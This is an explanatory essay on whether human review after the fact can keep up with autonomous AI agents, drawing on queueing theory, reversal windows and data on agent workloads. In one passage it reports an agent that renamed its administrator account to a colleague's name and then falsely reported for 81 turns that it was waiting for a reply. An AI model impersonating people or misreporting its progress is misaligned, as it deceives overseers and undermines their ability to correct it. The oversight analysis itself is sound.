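# Whether human review after the fact keeps pace with autonomous actions

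## How review after the action is meant to work

In after-the-fact review, a person checks an action once it has taken effect and can choose to undo it. Banks look into suspicious payments after the money has moved, and Wikipedia's volunteers check edits that readers can already see. People now review the actions of a growing number of AI agents in the same way. An agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works out the steps of a task and carries them out by operating other software. It can edit a file, send an email or pay out money while nobody is watching.

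Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop gives an agent access to her stock files, customer mailbox and payment account. Overnight, the agent corrects prices in a spreadsheet, answers forty customers and issues six refunds. One of those customers asked for £40 back for a damaged lamp, and the agent sent £400. At eight in the morning, the owner opens a log of everything the agent did. The mistake will be corrected only if she looks at the entry for that refund while the payment is still reversible, notices that the amount is wrong, and gets the £360 back.

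### Asking first and checking later

An alternative to later review is to make the agent ask first. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that does this. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system stops and asks the user. Scrolling a page never is, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button may or may not be, so a second language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

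When a person refuses a proposed action, no harm occurs and there is nothing to reverse. But the agent has to wait for an answer. The shop's agent would reach its first refund at one in the morning and sit idle until the owner woke up. Frequent questions also cause approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully after many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Review afterwards removes the waiting and lets the owner check everything in one sitting, but by then any wrong action has already happened and the time for reversing it is running out.

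In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh distinguish steering (setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts), real-time monitoring while it runs, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes. They find that most research on human oversight, and many of the agent systems they examined, lean towards post-hoc auditing.

Commercial products moved the same way in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the company's coding agent would stop asking users to approve each step, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. In September, OpenAI launched what *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents." Both companies kept checks before actions. Claude uses an automatic classifier to screen each action and block those it rates as risky, while OpenAI had already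 let customers of its earlier *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) product require permission for steps such as sending an email. Human review, however, has moved to after the work is done. At the self-driving company Nuro, according to Anthropic, research agents run overnight and hand over finished code changes for review by morning.

### The argument for judging outcomes

Two years earlier, *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had named this arrangement "post-facto validation" and argued for it. Its running example is an assistant with access to a user's mailbox. The user asks it to send an important email to their boss, but the assistant instead sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient.

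A person who approves actions in advance has to predict what the model's proposal, often a piece of code, will do. Predicting what code will do by reading it is notoriously hard. Looking at what it did is often much easier, since anyone can see that an email went to the wrong address. The argument for later review is therefore that the model should act first, then show the person the result so she can keep it or revert it. Patil and colleagues add the condition that either someone must be able to undo the action, or the damage it can do must have a limit that the user accepts in advance.

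Most of the paper concerns how to meet that condition. GoEx is a runtime, a layer of software that sits between the model and the outside world and executes the model's actions. It offers several kinds of undo:

- For requests to online services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs actions with their reversals. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reversal itself, and GoEx records whether it worked, so that in principle the model can be wrong only once about a given action. Developers who want guarantees can fill in the table beforehand.
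- For databases, the user chooses between a reversing operation that the model writes and a transaction that the database holds open until the user commits it or rolls it back. The open transaction gives a firm guarantee, but it slows the system down and can make other users wait.
- For files, GoEx relies on Git, the standard tool for keeping earlier versions of code.

The open transaction fits slightly awkwardly on this list because the change becomes permanent only when the user commits it. The user is approving the change in advance, with a very good preview, so we can infer little from its reliability about actions that have already taken effect.

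For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues fall back on what they call damage confinement. Nobody can recall an email after a certain time, so a user might let the agent read mail but not send it. They also describe a user who would tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but would not give the agent access to a bank account. In the furniture shop, a £50 limit on refunds would have stopped the £400 payment without anyone having to review it.

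The paper supports the first half of its argument, that people judge outcomes more easily than proposals, with examples rather than an experiment in which people try both. Patil and colleagues also concede that this depends on the task. They say that tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but that one might prefer to check the process behind an audit report.

Passi and Singh describe a case of the second kind from a biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly's speed was close enough to the group's average that the final figures fell within the accepted tolerance. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved the work, but the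 team found the error by going through the agent's steps. Reviewing steps is laborious, however. In another of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The wrong refund is harder to judge than the cake but easier than the audit report. The owner can't tell from the log entry "£400 refunded" that the amount is wrong, but the customer's message shows that the lamp cost £40. Reviewers can easily judge an outcome when they already know what it should have been, and a log entry alone often leaves that out.

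Undo, the second half of the argument, has problems too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a bad record and its consequences. Work on undoing effects outside the system, such as a payment, was rarer still. The survey counted research papers, not products, but the result suggests that designers have thought much less about undo than about action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that undo should cover consequences as well as commands, since restoring a file on one's own computer does not retract a version that is already public. Patil and colleagues note that when feedback comes late, further work may already depend on the error. If the shop's agent enters a wrong price at midnight and three customers order at that price before breakfast, correcting the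 spreadsheet still leaves three orders to sort out.

Later proposals return to involving a human before irreversible actions take effect. *Parallax* (2026), a design for agents with built-in rollback, calls for human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) holds that someone must be able to intervene in irreversible actions in real time. After-the-fact review is therefore a proposal for the reversible part of an agent's work, and its usefulness depends heavily on how large that part is.

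### The terms

The *reversal window* is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it without too much expense or effort. Suppose the payment company lets the furniture shop cancel a refund within twelve hours. The agent paid the £400 refund at one in the morning, so the window closes at one in the afternoon. *Detection latency* is the time between a wrong action and someone recognising that it was wrong. If the owner notices the mistake at half past eight that morning, the latency is seven and a half hours and she can still cancel. If she first hears of it from her accountant at the end of the month, the window has closed and she can only write to the customer to ask for the money back.

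*Review capacity* is the number of items the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose the owner can review 50 a day and the agent sends her 60. *Utilisation* is the number of items that arrive in that time divided by capacity, here 1.2. If utilisation stays above 1, the *backlog* of items waiting for review grows without limit. Hers grows by 10 a day and reaches 300 after a month. The *in-time share* is the share of items sent for review that someone examines before their reversal window closes.

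Software often chooses what the person sees. An *alert* is an item that software flags for a person to examine, and a *false positive* is an alert that turns out to be harmless. *Rubber-stamping* means signing off on an item without examining it. It is hard to detect from outside because it clears the backlog and pushes the recorded in-time share towards 100%. *Remediation* means finding and correcting the effects of wrong actions already taken, often in bulk. The owner would have to do this if she learned that the agent had been misreading her refund policy for three weeks.

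### Four factors

The chain from the wrong refund to the recovered money can be written as a product:

> Share of wrong actions undone = P(selected for review) × P(reached in time, if selected) × P(recognised as wrong, if reached) × P(successfully undone, if recognised)

P stands for probability. Each factor covers only the wrong actions left after the one before, so the formula doesn't assume the factors are independent.

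Suppose an agent takes 1,000 wrong actions over some months. Half of them enter the review queue. Reviewers reach 80% of those in time, recognise 40% of the ones they reach, and manage to undo 90% of the ones they recognise. The values are invented, but none of them is outlandish:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144, or about 14%

| Stage | Wrong actions still in the chain | Lost at this stage |
|---|---:|---:|
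| Agent acts | 1,000 | – |
| Selected for review | 500 | 500 |
| Reached in time | 400 | 100 |
| Recognised as wrong | 160 | 240 |
| Successfully undone | 144 | 16 |

So 856 of the 1,000 mistakes stand. The company running this agent could still truthfully report that it reviews 80% of queued items on time. At that rate, reviewers could undo at most 80% of the wrong actions, and possibly almost none. If the other three factors were each 95%, they would undo 69%. If selection were 50%, recognition 10% and successful reversal 50%, they would undo 2%. Hiring enough people to review every queued item on time would raise the share of mistakes undone from 14% to 18%, while doubling the recognition rate would raise it to 29%.

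The 80% may also overstate the second factor, because a company's in-time share normally covers everything in the queue, while the second factor covers only the wrong actions there. If a queue holds 100 items, ten of them wrong, and reviewers clear the easy ones first, the 20 items that go past their deadline could include all ten wrong ones. The in-time share would then be 80%, but the second factor would be zero.

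A company also can't always raise one factor without lowering another. Suppose the reviewers in the example respond to their 14% by putting every action in the queue, but can still examine only as many items as before. Selection rises from 50% to 100%, the share reached in time falls from 80% to 40%, and the product stays at 14%. This assumes that they pick items at random rather than choosing the suspicious ones. A longer queue may also make them read faster, which would lower recognition and bring the product below 14%.

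The formula counts a misfiled document and a £400 refund as one mistake each. It leaves out harm done before a mistake is reversed, as well as mistakes discovered in other ways, such as through a customer complaint. An automatic filter like Claude's reduces the number of wrong actions, but the formula still applies to those the filter misses, which may be harder to recognise.

Even so, the calculation helps compare review afterwards with approval beforehand. If an agent asks before every action, the share of wrong actions stopped is the share that people recognise from the proposal. With review afterwards, the share they recognise from the outcome is multiplied by three further factors, which in the example come to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To stop as many mistakes, people would therefore have to recognise a bad outcome about 2.8 times as often as a bad proposal. That is demanding but perhaps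 achievable. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, people approving an agent's commands stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so recognising 38% of bad outcomes would be enough to match them. Even at equal rates, approval would prevent more harm, since a refused action never hurts anyone, while review afterwards would be faster. Where nobody can undo the action, the fourth factor is zero, so even inattentive approval stops more mistakes than the most careful reading of the log.

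## How much agents do and how much there is to read

The furniture shop's owner may not reach the £400 refund in time, depending partly on how much else is in the log. With six refunds and forty emails, she can read everything over breakfast. Some companies now run agents on such a scale that nobody could read everything they do. The most detailed figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), a study of the company's own staff by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues.

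### Six agent hours to one employee hour

Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages, a staff survey and hiring scorecards with 17 interviews. They found that by August 2026, interactive agents, which an employee starts and directs, ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Dominguez's newsletter *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026). Neither ratio includes agents that run entirely on their own. With those included, agent hours had already exceeded human hours in March.

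Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), explains how the hours were counted. Agent hours include the time a model spends generating output and using tools. They also include the time of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, so four subagents that each run for fifteen minutes add an hour. For people, the researchers multiplied the headcount by 40 hours a week. If employees worked 60 hours, the ratio of agent hours to human hours would be four to one.

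It also matters whether idle time counts. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person's input, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). The researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes, but Park's description of the rule doesn't make clear whether shorter waits count. Agents worked six hours for each employee hour if shorter waits are excluded, but may have worked as little as 1.2 hours (20% of six) if they are included. Assuming a 40-hour week, agents worked more hours than people in either case, but it is uncertain how many more.

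Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The 80% figure alone doesn't prove this, since an agent may be waiting for someone who is at lunch and in no hurry. Hochstein, in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The interviews do suggest that attention is scarce, though. One engineer complained that agents express the same level of concern whether they need trivial or urgent help. People then have to read each request to find out whether it needs their attention.

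Staff have responded partly by managing agents instead of reading their output. The researchers call this "meta-work," which includes writing plans for other agents, building dashboards and getting one agent to review another. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to an automatic classifier that sorted 2,000 one-line chat summaries. We can't infer that people spend twice as long checking agents' output, because the figures are shares of sessions rather than working hours and much meta-work is preparation.

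### Reading everything

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents write. They counted each token (a word fragment that a model produces) as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. The last two columns below are calculated from his hours, assuming a full-time reader works 40 hours a week.

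| Department | Hours to read one employee's weekly agent output | Words | Full-time readers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 0.3 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 0.65 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 1.1 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6,360,000 | 10.6 |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week would still fall 256 hours behind. To have people read it all, Anthropic would have to hire more than ten full-time readers for each engineer.

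Reading is also quicker than checking. A person can read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, but a finance employee who compares each figure with an invoice will go much more slowly, and so will an engineer who traces what a piece of code does. But agents also produce plenty of text that hardly anyone would want to check, such as abandoned drafts and routine commands. The table is best read as an estimate of the time needed to read everything once. A proper review may take more or less time.

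### Longer runs with fewer interventions

Anthropic's staff are not typical users, because their employer makes the agents. One of them also told the researchers about an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is broader, covering customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, as well as its own engineers. It cites a 2025 survey of practitioners in which Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by humans.

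The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed much more than the median did. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, though this figure fell somewhat afterwards as many new users joined. These figures predate the always-on agents of autumn 2026, so they probably understate how long agents now run without anyone looking.

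Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a set of interactive charts based on the company's previous staff study, gives a similar trend for earlier months. The number of consecutive tool calls rose from 9.8 around February 2025 to 21.2 around August. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a command, so someone who checked only at the end of such a run would have had about twice as many actions to review in August as in February.

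New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving steps to active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks that need more input. A user can interrupt an agent only while watching it, so the shop's owner cannot stop her agent from paying the refund while she is asleep.

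The waiting that frustrates Anthropic's staff has also limited how much they have to review. If agents are active for only 20% of a session, removing every wait would let them do up to five times as much in the same time. Dropping permission requests would achieve only a small part of that, because Claude Code asked for approval or confirmation in 11% of the cases where it stopped itself. It stopped more often, in 35% of cases, to offer a choice between approaches. An agent that made those choices alone would leave people more work to check later, including the results of choices they would have made differently.

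### Actions, runs and results

How much of an agent's output reviewers see depends on whether they check each action, each session or only the final result. Their total review time is the number of items they check multiplied by the time each one takes.

When people review each action, the burden grows with the number of steps. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' own agents, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation the company offers is that approving every step becomes less practical as steps multiply. The figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

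Reviewing whole sessions instead of single actions makes the queue shorter but doesn't necessarily save much time. A log of 98 actions becomes one item, but a reviewer who wants to know what happened still has to read all 98. She switches between tasks less and can see how the steps fit together. If her employer measures only how many items she clears, though, she can now clear a whole session by skimming it.

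How much a reviewer has to read depends on how long the agent worked, unless they read only the final result. For example, Passi and Singh's log about presidents' birthplaces is 7,230 words long. Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents, produced the log. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read it and a few seconds to read the answer. Someone who asked ten such questions a day and read every log would spend almost five hours reading them.

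Agents that work together give a reviewer more to check because they write to each other as well as to the user. One agent may also build on another's mistake, so a reviewer judging the last agent's work may have to trace a claim back through several handovers. The number of pairs that can exchange messages grows quickly, from ten with five agents to 45 with ten. An orchestrator reduces these to one link per specialist agent, but it also has to pass information between the specialists, and an error it makes can affect them all.

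The log may also be incomplete. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. If the furniture shop's agent agrees a delivery with a supplier's agent, the owner can read the messages between them but probably can't see how the supplier's agent arrived at its answers.

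*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that suggests another way to measure an agent's activity, by counting only the actions that change something outside the agent. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, didn't look Turner up. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

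A reviewer with a list of outside changes would have had two items to check, both of them mistakes. Checking such a list is much less work than reading the log, and it suits a review meant to undo things. But the software has to record every outside change, and Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which outside changes have already happened.

### What people can leave unread

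Employers don't read every draft their employees write, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should read every token from an agent. Anthropic similarly argues that people don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. In its sample of tool calls, the company rated the vast majority as low-risk and only 0.8% as irreversible.

The employment study also contains some evidence that agents' work is sound even though nobody reads all of it. Wilmers and colleagues compared code agents wrote for a person with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to Park, they measured how much of each kind of code engineers deleted within 90 days, deleted while fixing bugs or explicitly reverted, and found no difference. This is encouraging, but engineers revert only the mistakes they notice. If they examine agents' code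 less carefully, it could contain more errors and still be reverted equally often. Code is also easier to test than most work. Anthropic observes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

Reviewers still have to choose what to read, even though the objection is right that 424 hours is not a realistic target. An engineer who set aside one eight-hour day a week could read 1.9% of what her agents write, while a colleague in marketing could read two-thirds in the same time. The marketing employee could choose badly and still read most of the output, but the value of the engineer's review depends almost entirely on which 2% she reads, and therefore on how well sampling or automated first checks select it.

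A reviewer who checks only the results misses side effects, as well as faulty steps behind correct answers, as in the fruit-fly analysis. In the Alex Turner case, such a reviewer would have found no repository and no server, and concluded correctly that the task had failed. She would have had no reason to suspect that an administrator's account now had a colleague's name.

Results also leave out warnings that appeared during the run. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, usually long before they became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. A careful reader of the log would have had a chance to notice the error, but someone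 who saw only the answer would have had to know already that it was wrong.

In 26 of 58 failed Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The log records the crash, but a reviewer who sees only the answer could easily mistake it for the agents' conclusion.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often a good-looking result hides a fault. They dropped seven logs longer than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass." At six characters a word, including spaces, that limit is about 33,000 words, or a little over two hours of reading. An Anthropic engineer's agents write nearly 200 times that much in a week.

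Even reviewers who check only results have more work, because agents help people produce more results. Dominguez reports that commits (saved code changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and contracts per legal employee to 3.1 times. If each contract takes as long to check as it did before, someone who used to spend eight hours a week checking contracts now needs about 25.

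## When a review queue misses its deadlines

A reviewer who has eight hours a week for contracts that need 25 hours of checking will fall behind. How many she checks on time depends on how long each contract can wait, how unevenly they arrive and which ones she picks up first. Such questions belong to queueing theory, a branch of probability that began with the study of telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. In 2026 several researchers applied it to people who oversee AI agents.

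### Arrivals, capacity and waiting

Suppose a payments company lets agents issue refunds and employs 20 reviewers to check them afterwards. Each review takes 12 minutes on average, so the team can check 100 refunds an hour. Queueing theorists write μ (mu) for this capacity and λ (lambda) for the average number of arrivals an hour. If an average of 95 refunds arrive an hour, utilisation is λ/μ, or 95%.

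The backlog changes from one hour to the next by a simple rule:

> Backlog next hour = max(0, backlog now + arrivals − capacity)

*AI Space Physics* (2026) and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) both use this equation to describe institutions that review AI output. The zero in it explains why queues form even when a team has enough capacity on average. Reviewers can't check refunds that agents haven't issued yet. If only 80 arrive in one hour, the team has time for 20 more, but it can't save that time for later. If 110 arrive in the next hour, ten have to wait. For the same reason, capacity has to exceed average arrivals. If both are 100 an hour and arrivals vary at random, the backlog grows without limit in the long run.

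Another basic result, Little's law, connects the number of items in a queue with the time they spend there:

> L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items waiting or under review, λ is the average arrival rate, and W is the average time from arrival to the end of the review. If 95 refunds arrive an hour and an average of 19 are waiting or under review, each takes an average of 19/95 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) assumes steady conditions but almost nothing about the pattern of arrivals, the length of reviews, the number of reviewers or the order in which they work.

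A manager can therefore estimate the average delay from two counts, without timing anything. The law also implies that reviewers can't shorten the average wait by changing the order of work, because taking one refund sooner makes another wait longer. The exception is if they start to favour quick items.

### Just below full capacity

An average is of limited use when every refund has a deadline. The simplest way to estimate how many miss it is to treat the 20 reviewers as one person who works 20 times as fast. Refunds arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If this reviewer takes refunds in order of arrival, the chance that one spends more than d hours in the system is

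> P(late) = exp(−(μ − λ)d)

Suppose the company can cancel a refund for one hour. About 0.7% of reviews are late when 95 refunds arrive an hour (exp(−5)), and 37% are late when 99 arrive (exp(−1)). An increase of about 4% in arrivals makes late reviews more than 50 times as common because the chance of being late depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, which has shrunk from five reviews an hour to one.

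This makes averages a poor test of whether a queue is fast enough. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for controlling agents in regulated businesses, in which some actions wait for a person's decision. In its worked example, the software holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more for ten minutes and denies them if nobody answers. Besanson counts such a queue as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. It is right to compare those two times, but using the average wait is too lenient. With 99 refunds an hour, the average wait before a review starts is 59 minutes, just inside the one-hour window, yet 36% of refunds wait longer than an hour. A limit on the share of late reviews would be safer.

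After-the-fact review has no direct counterpart to the automatic denial, because the company has already paid the refund. It could cancel every unreviewed refund shortly before its window closes, but most of those refunds would be correct.

### Above full capacity

If 120 refunds arrive every hour and the team can check only 100, the backlog grows by 20 refunds an hour and the wait for review grows by 12 minutes. After five hours, a new refund waits a full hour. If the deadline for review is one hour, reviewers who work in order of arrival will miss it for every later refund, even though they are working at full capacity. With a 24-hour deadline, the same thing happens after five days.

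The team still finishes 100 reviews an hour, so missed deadlines don't show up in the number of completed reviews. They would show up only in the age of the queue, which Reid and colleagues recommend tracking as well as approvals per hour.

A short overload can keep making reviews late after it ends. Suppose 120 refunds an hour arrive for ten hours, 200 more in total than the team can review in that time, and arrivals then fall to 90 an hour. All 600 refunds that arrive in the last five hours of the surge are reviewed late. The backlog of 200 then shrinks by only ten an hour, so it takes another ten hours before new refunds wait less than an hour. Another 900 arrive during those ten hours and are also reviewed late, bringing the total number of useless reviews to 1,500.

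### Skipping what has expired

The team can avoid most of this loss by skipping refunds it can no longer cancel. If 120 arrive an hour, it then examines 100 of them, or 83%, in time. In the ten-hour surge, it leaves 100 refunds unexamined instead of examining 1,500 too late.

Skipping also helps a team that is not overloaded. Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues (2011), in *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging*, compared queues in which late items leave with queues in which the server finishes everything. For a queue close to full capacity, their result can be written as

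> Share lost when expired items leave ≈ P/(1 − P) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here P is the share that would be late if reviewers finished everything, and ρ (rho) is utilisation. The table applies the formulas to the refund team with a one-hour window. The 17% entry is the excess of 20 divided by 120.

| Refunds arriving per hour | Late if reviewers check everything in order | Lost if they skip expired refunds |
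|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 98 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 99 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 100 | Rises towards 100% | 1% |
| 120 | Rises towards 100% | 17% |

The difference at 99 an hour is so large because the team has only one spare review an hour to catch up. Once it falls an hour behind, it stays behind for a long time, and each late refund it reviews makes the next one late too. Kruk and colleagues also simulated a queue at 98% utilisation, with a billion arrivals for each setting. When the deadlines were fairly long, removing late items cut the amount of work that missed its deadline by a factor of 40 to 50.

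Reviewers can follow this rule only if the software records when each window closes. In a lasting overload, a team that takes the oldest unexpired refund first will open each one just before its deadline. If the review takes 12 minutes and the cancellation another five, every window will close before the team can cancel the refund. The team should therefore skip any refund with less than about 20 minutes left. It can still review 100 an hour, and it will have time to act on what it finds.

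The company should separately list the refunds that reviewers skipped as unexamined, because some are still wrong and may need fixing later.

### Newest first

Reviewers could instead take the newest refund first. With 120 arrivals an hour, they would again examine about 83% in time, after an average wait of three minutes. That leaves much more time to cancel a wrong refund than opening each one at the last moment. The other refunds would stay at the bottom of the pile.

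Computer engineers use the same method. Uber's *From static rate limiting to intelligent load management* describes how an overloaded database wastes work on old requests that clients have abandoned or resent, while newer requests that could still succeed wait behind them. Uber's system switches to newest-first order under overload. According to Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, servers waste work on replies that miss their deadline, and clients' retries add to the overload.

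The comparison is limited because a user whose database request fails usually knows about it and can repeat it, while nobody may know about a wrong refund that reviewers never opened. Someone could also exploit newest-first order. A customer might follow a fraudulent claim with a burst of harmless requests so that reviewers never get back to the claim. Picking at random from the unexpired refunds would make this harder, though reviewers would reach some refunds later.

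### When windows differ

Every refund so far has had the same one-hour window, but the windows for an agent's actions usually differ in length. The company might be able to cancel a card refund for an hour and a bank transfer until the end of the day, and correct an address in its own records at any time. Reviewers can then follow the earliest-deadline-first rule, always taking the item whose window closes soonest. If all windows are equally long, this is the same as reviewing items in order of arrival.

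A swap shows why it works to review the item with the earliest deadline first. Suppose a reviewer plans to check a transfer that expires at noon before a refund that expires at ten, and both take equally long to check. If she swaps them, the refund is checked sooner and the transfer takes the refund's old place. If that place was early enough for the refund, it is also early enough for the transfer, so the swap can't reduce the number of items checked in time. Repeating this whenever two items are in the wrong order puts the whole queue in order of deadline.

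Bhattacharya and Ephremides (1989), in *Optimal Scheduling with Strict Deadlines*, used arguments of this kind to prove that the rule minimises the number of lost items under fairly general conditions. Atar, Biswas and Kaspi (2013), in *Fluid limits of G/G/1+G queues*, cite another proof, by Panwar, Towsley and Wolf, for random arrivals and a single server that never sits idle while work is waiting, never interrupts an item and must start each item before its deadline. Kruk and colleagues instead allow interruptions and require the server to finish each item before its deadline. They prove that the rule minimises the amount of lost work, measured in hours.

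The order that leaves the least review work undone may not complete the most cases. Suppose that at nine o'clock one case needs an hour and expires at ten, while three others need 20 minutes each and expire at five past ten. If the reviewer works by earliest deadline, she finishes the long case at ten and has five minutes left for the others. She completes one case and leaves 55 minutes of review undone. If she starts with the short cases, she completes three and leaves 60 minutes undone. A reviewer who knows roughly how long each case will take can therefore sometimes complete more cases than she would by following the earliest deadline.

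The rule also fails badly if expired items stay in the queue, because the item that expired longest ago has the earliest deadline. An overloaded team that never removed expired items would start with the ones where review was least likely to help.

None of these proofs gives a £4,000 payment more weight than a £4 one. In practice the stakes matter, but they are hard to combine with deadlines. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's attention, and finds that adding a task can reverse which of two others the person should answer first, so a fixed ranking would get the order wrong. The paper also finds that agents lower the total cost if they can withdraw questions they have since answered themselves. By analogy, an agent that cancelled its own wrong refund could mark it as corrected, so that reviewers could leave it until they had time.

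### Turning items away at the door

When a queue is too long, reviewers can refuse new items instead of waiting for them to expire. *Admission Control in Multi-server Systems Under Binary Reward Structure* (2022) analyses a service that earns one unit for each customer who waits no longer than a fixed time. Serving a customer who has waited longer uses capacity but earns nothing. The best policy is to admit customers until the number in the system reaches a threshold and refuse the rest. For the refund team, the threshold would be near 100, since the expected wait for a refund that joins a longer queue is more than an hour.

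A threshold gives roughly the same 83% as skipping expired refunds, but the company learns at once which refunds nobody will examine, rather than an hour later, when it is too late to act on them. It therefore has time to run an automatic check on those refunds or cancel the most suspicious.

The threshold can also distort the statistics. Little pointed out that his law still holds for systems that turn arrivals away, either if the arrival rate, λ, excludes those arrivals or if they count as waiting zero time. But if a company counted unexamined refunds as zero-minute waits, its average delay would look shorter the more refunds it left unexamined.

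The other option is to limit the flow of actions as well as the queue. Reid and colleagues would require a system to slow its agents or pause the less important ones when reviewers reach capacity, unless it can add reviewers.

### Callers who hang up

When a call centre is overloaded, some callers hang up, which partly relieves the overload. The Erlang-A model, a standard tool for staffing call centres, accounts for this by assigning each caller a random maximum waiting time, after which they leave the queue if nobody has answered. Even if 120 people call every hour and the staff can answer only 100, enough callers hang up to keep the queue from growing forever.

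A refund whose review deadline has passed stays in the queue unless someone removes it, and it takes as long to examine as a fresh one. Erlang-A, a queueing model used to staff call centers, assumes that callers hang up if they wait too long. A company that used it to plan its review team would therefore be assuming that reviewers skip expired items, which may not be true.

The Erlang-A queueing model assumes that people who hang up won't call back, which is sometimes wrong even for telephones. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies call centres for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where people who hang up often need to call again. Erlang-A leaves out these repeat calls, so it recommends too few staff. A model that includes them gives a significantly higher staffing estimate.

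Wrong refunds can also create work later, as complaints or accounting discrepancies. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) include this work in their model of people reviewing AI output, in *Queue & AI*. The human time for each item is the review time plus, if an error escapes, the time to repair it later. They stress that average task times can look excellent while a few long repairs hold up the queue.

The refund team has 1,200 minutes of reviewing time an hour, and checking the 95 refunds that arrive each hour takes 1,140. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and the team can cancel one almost instantly within the window but needs two hours to recover the money afterwards. The team can just keep up if it reviews refunds on time. If it falls behind and every wrong refund expires, repairs add 0.95 × 120 = 114 minutes an hour, for a total of 1,254. The team could then stay overloaded after the surge that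 caused the delay had ended, even with arrivals back at 95 an hour, until it hired help or stopped reviewing expired refunds and left the repairs to someone else.

### Bursts, nights and weekends

Agents rarely produce work at an even pace. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula that separates the effect of utilisation from that of variability:

> Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average service time

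The average service time here is 36 seconds because the whole team completes 100 reviews an hour. c² measures how much review times vary and is 1 for the exponential distribution. If every review took the same time, c² would be 0 and the average wait would halve. If nine reviews in ten took half the average time and the tenth took 5.5 times the average, the wait would be 63% longer than in the exponential case. A queue that mixes single refunds with logs of 98 actions will therefore have longer waits than its average review time suggests.

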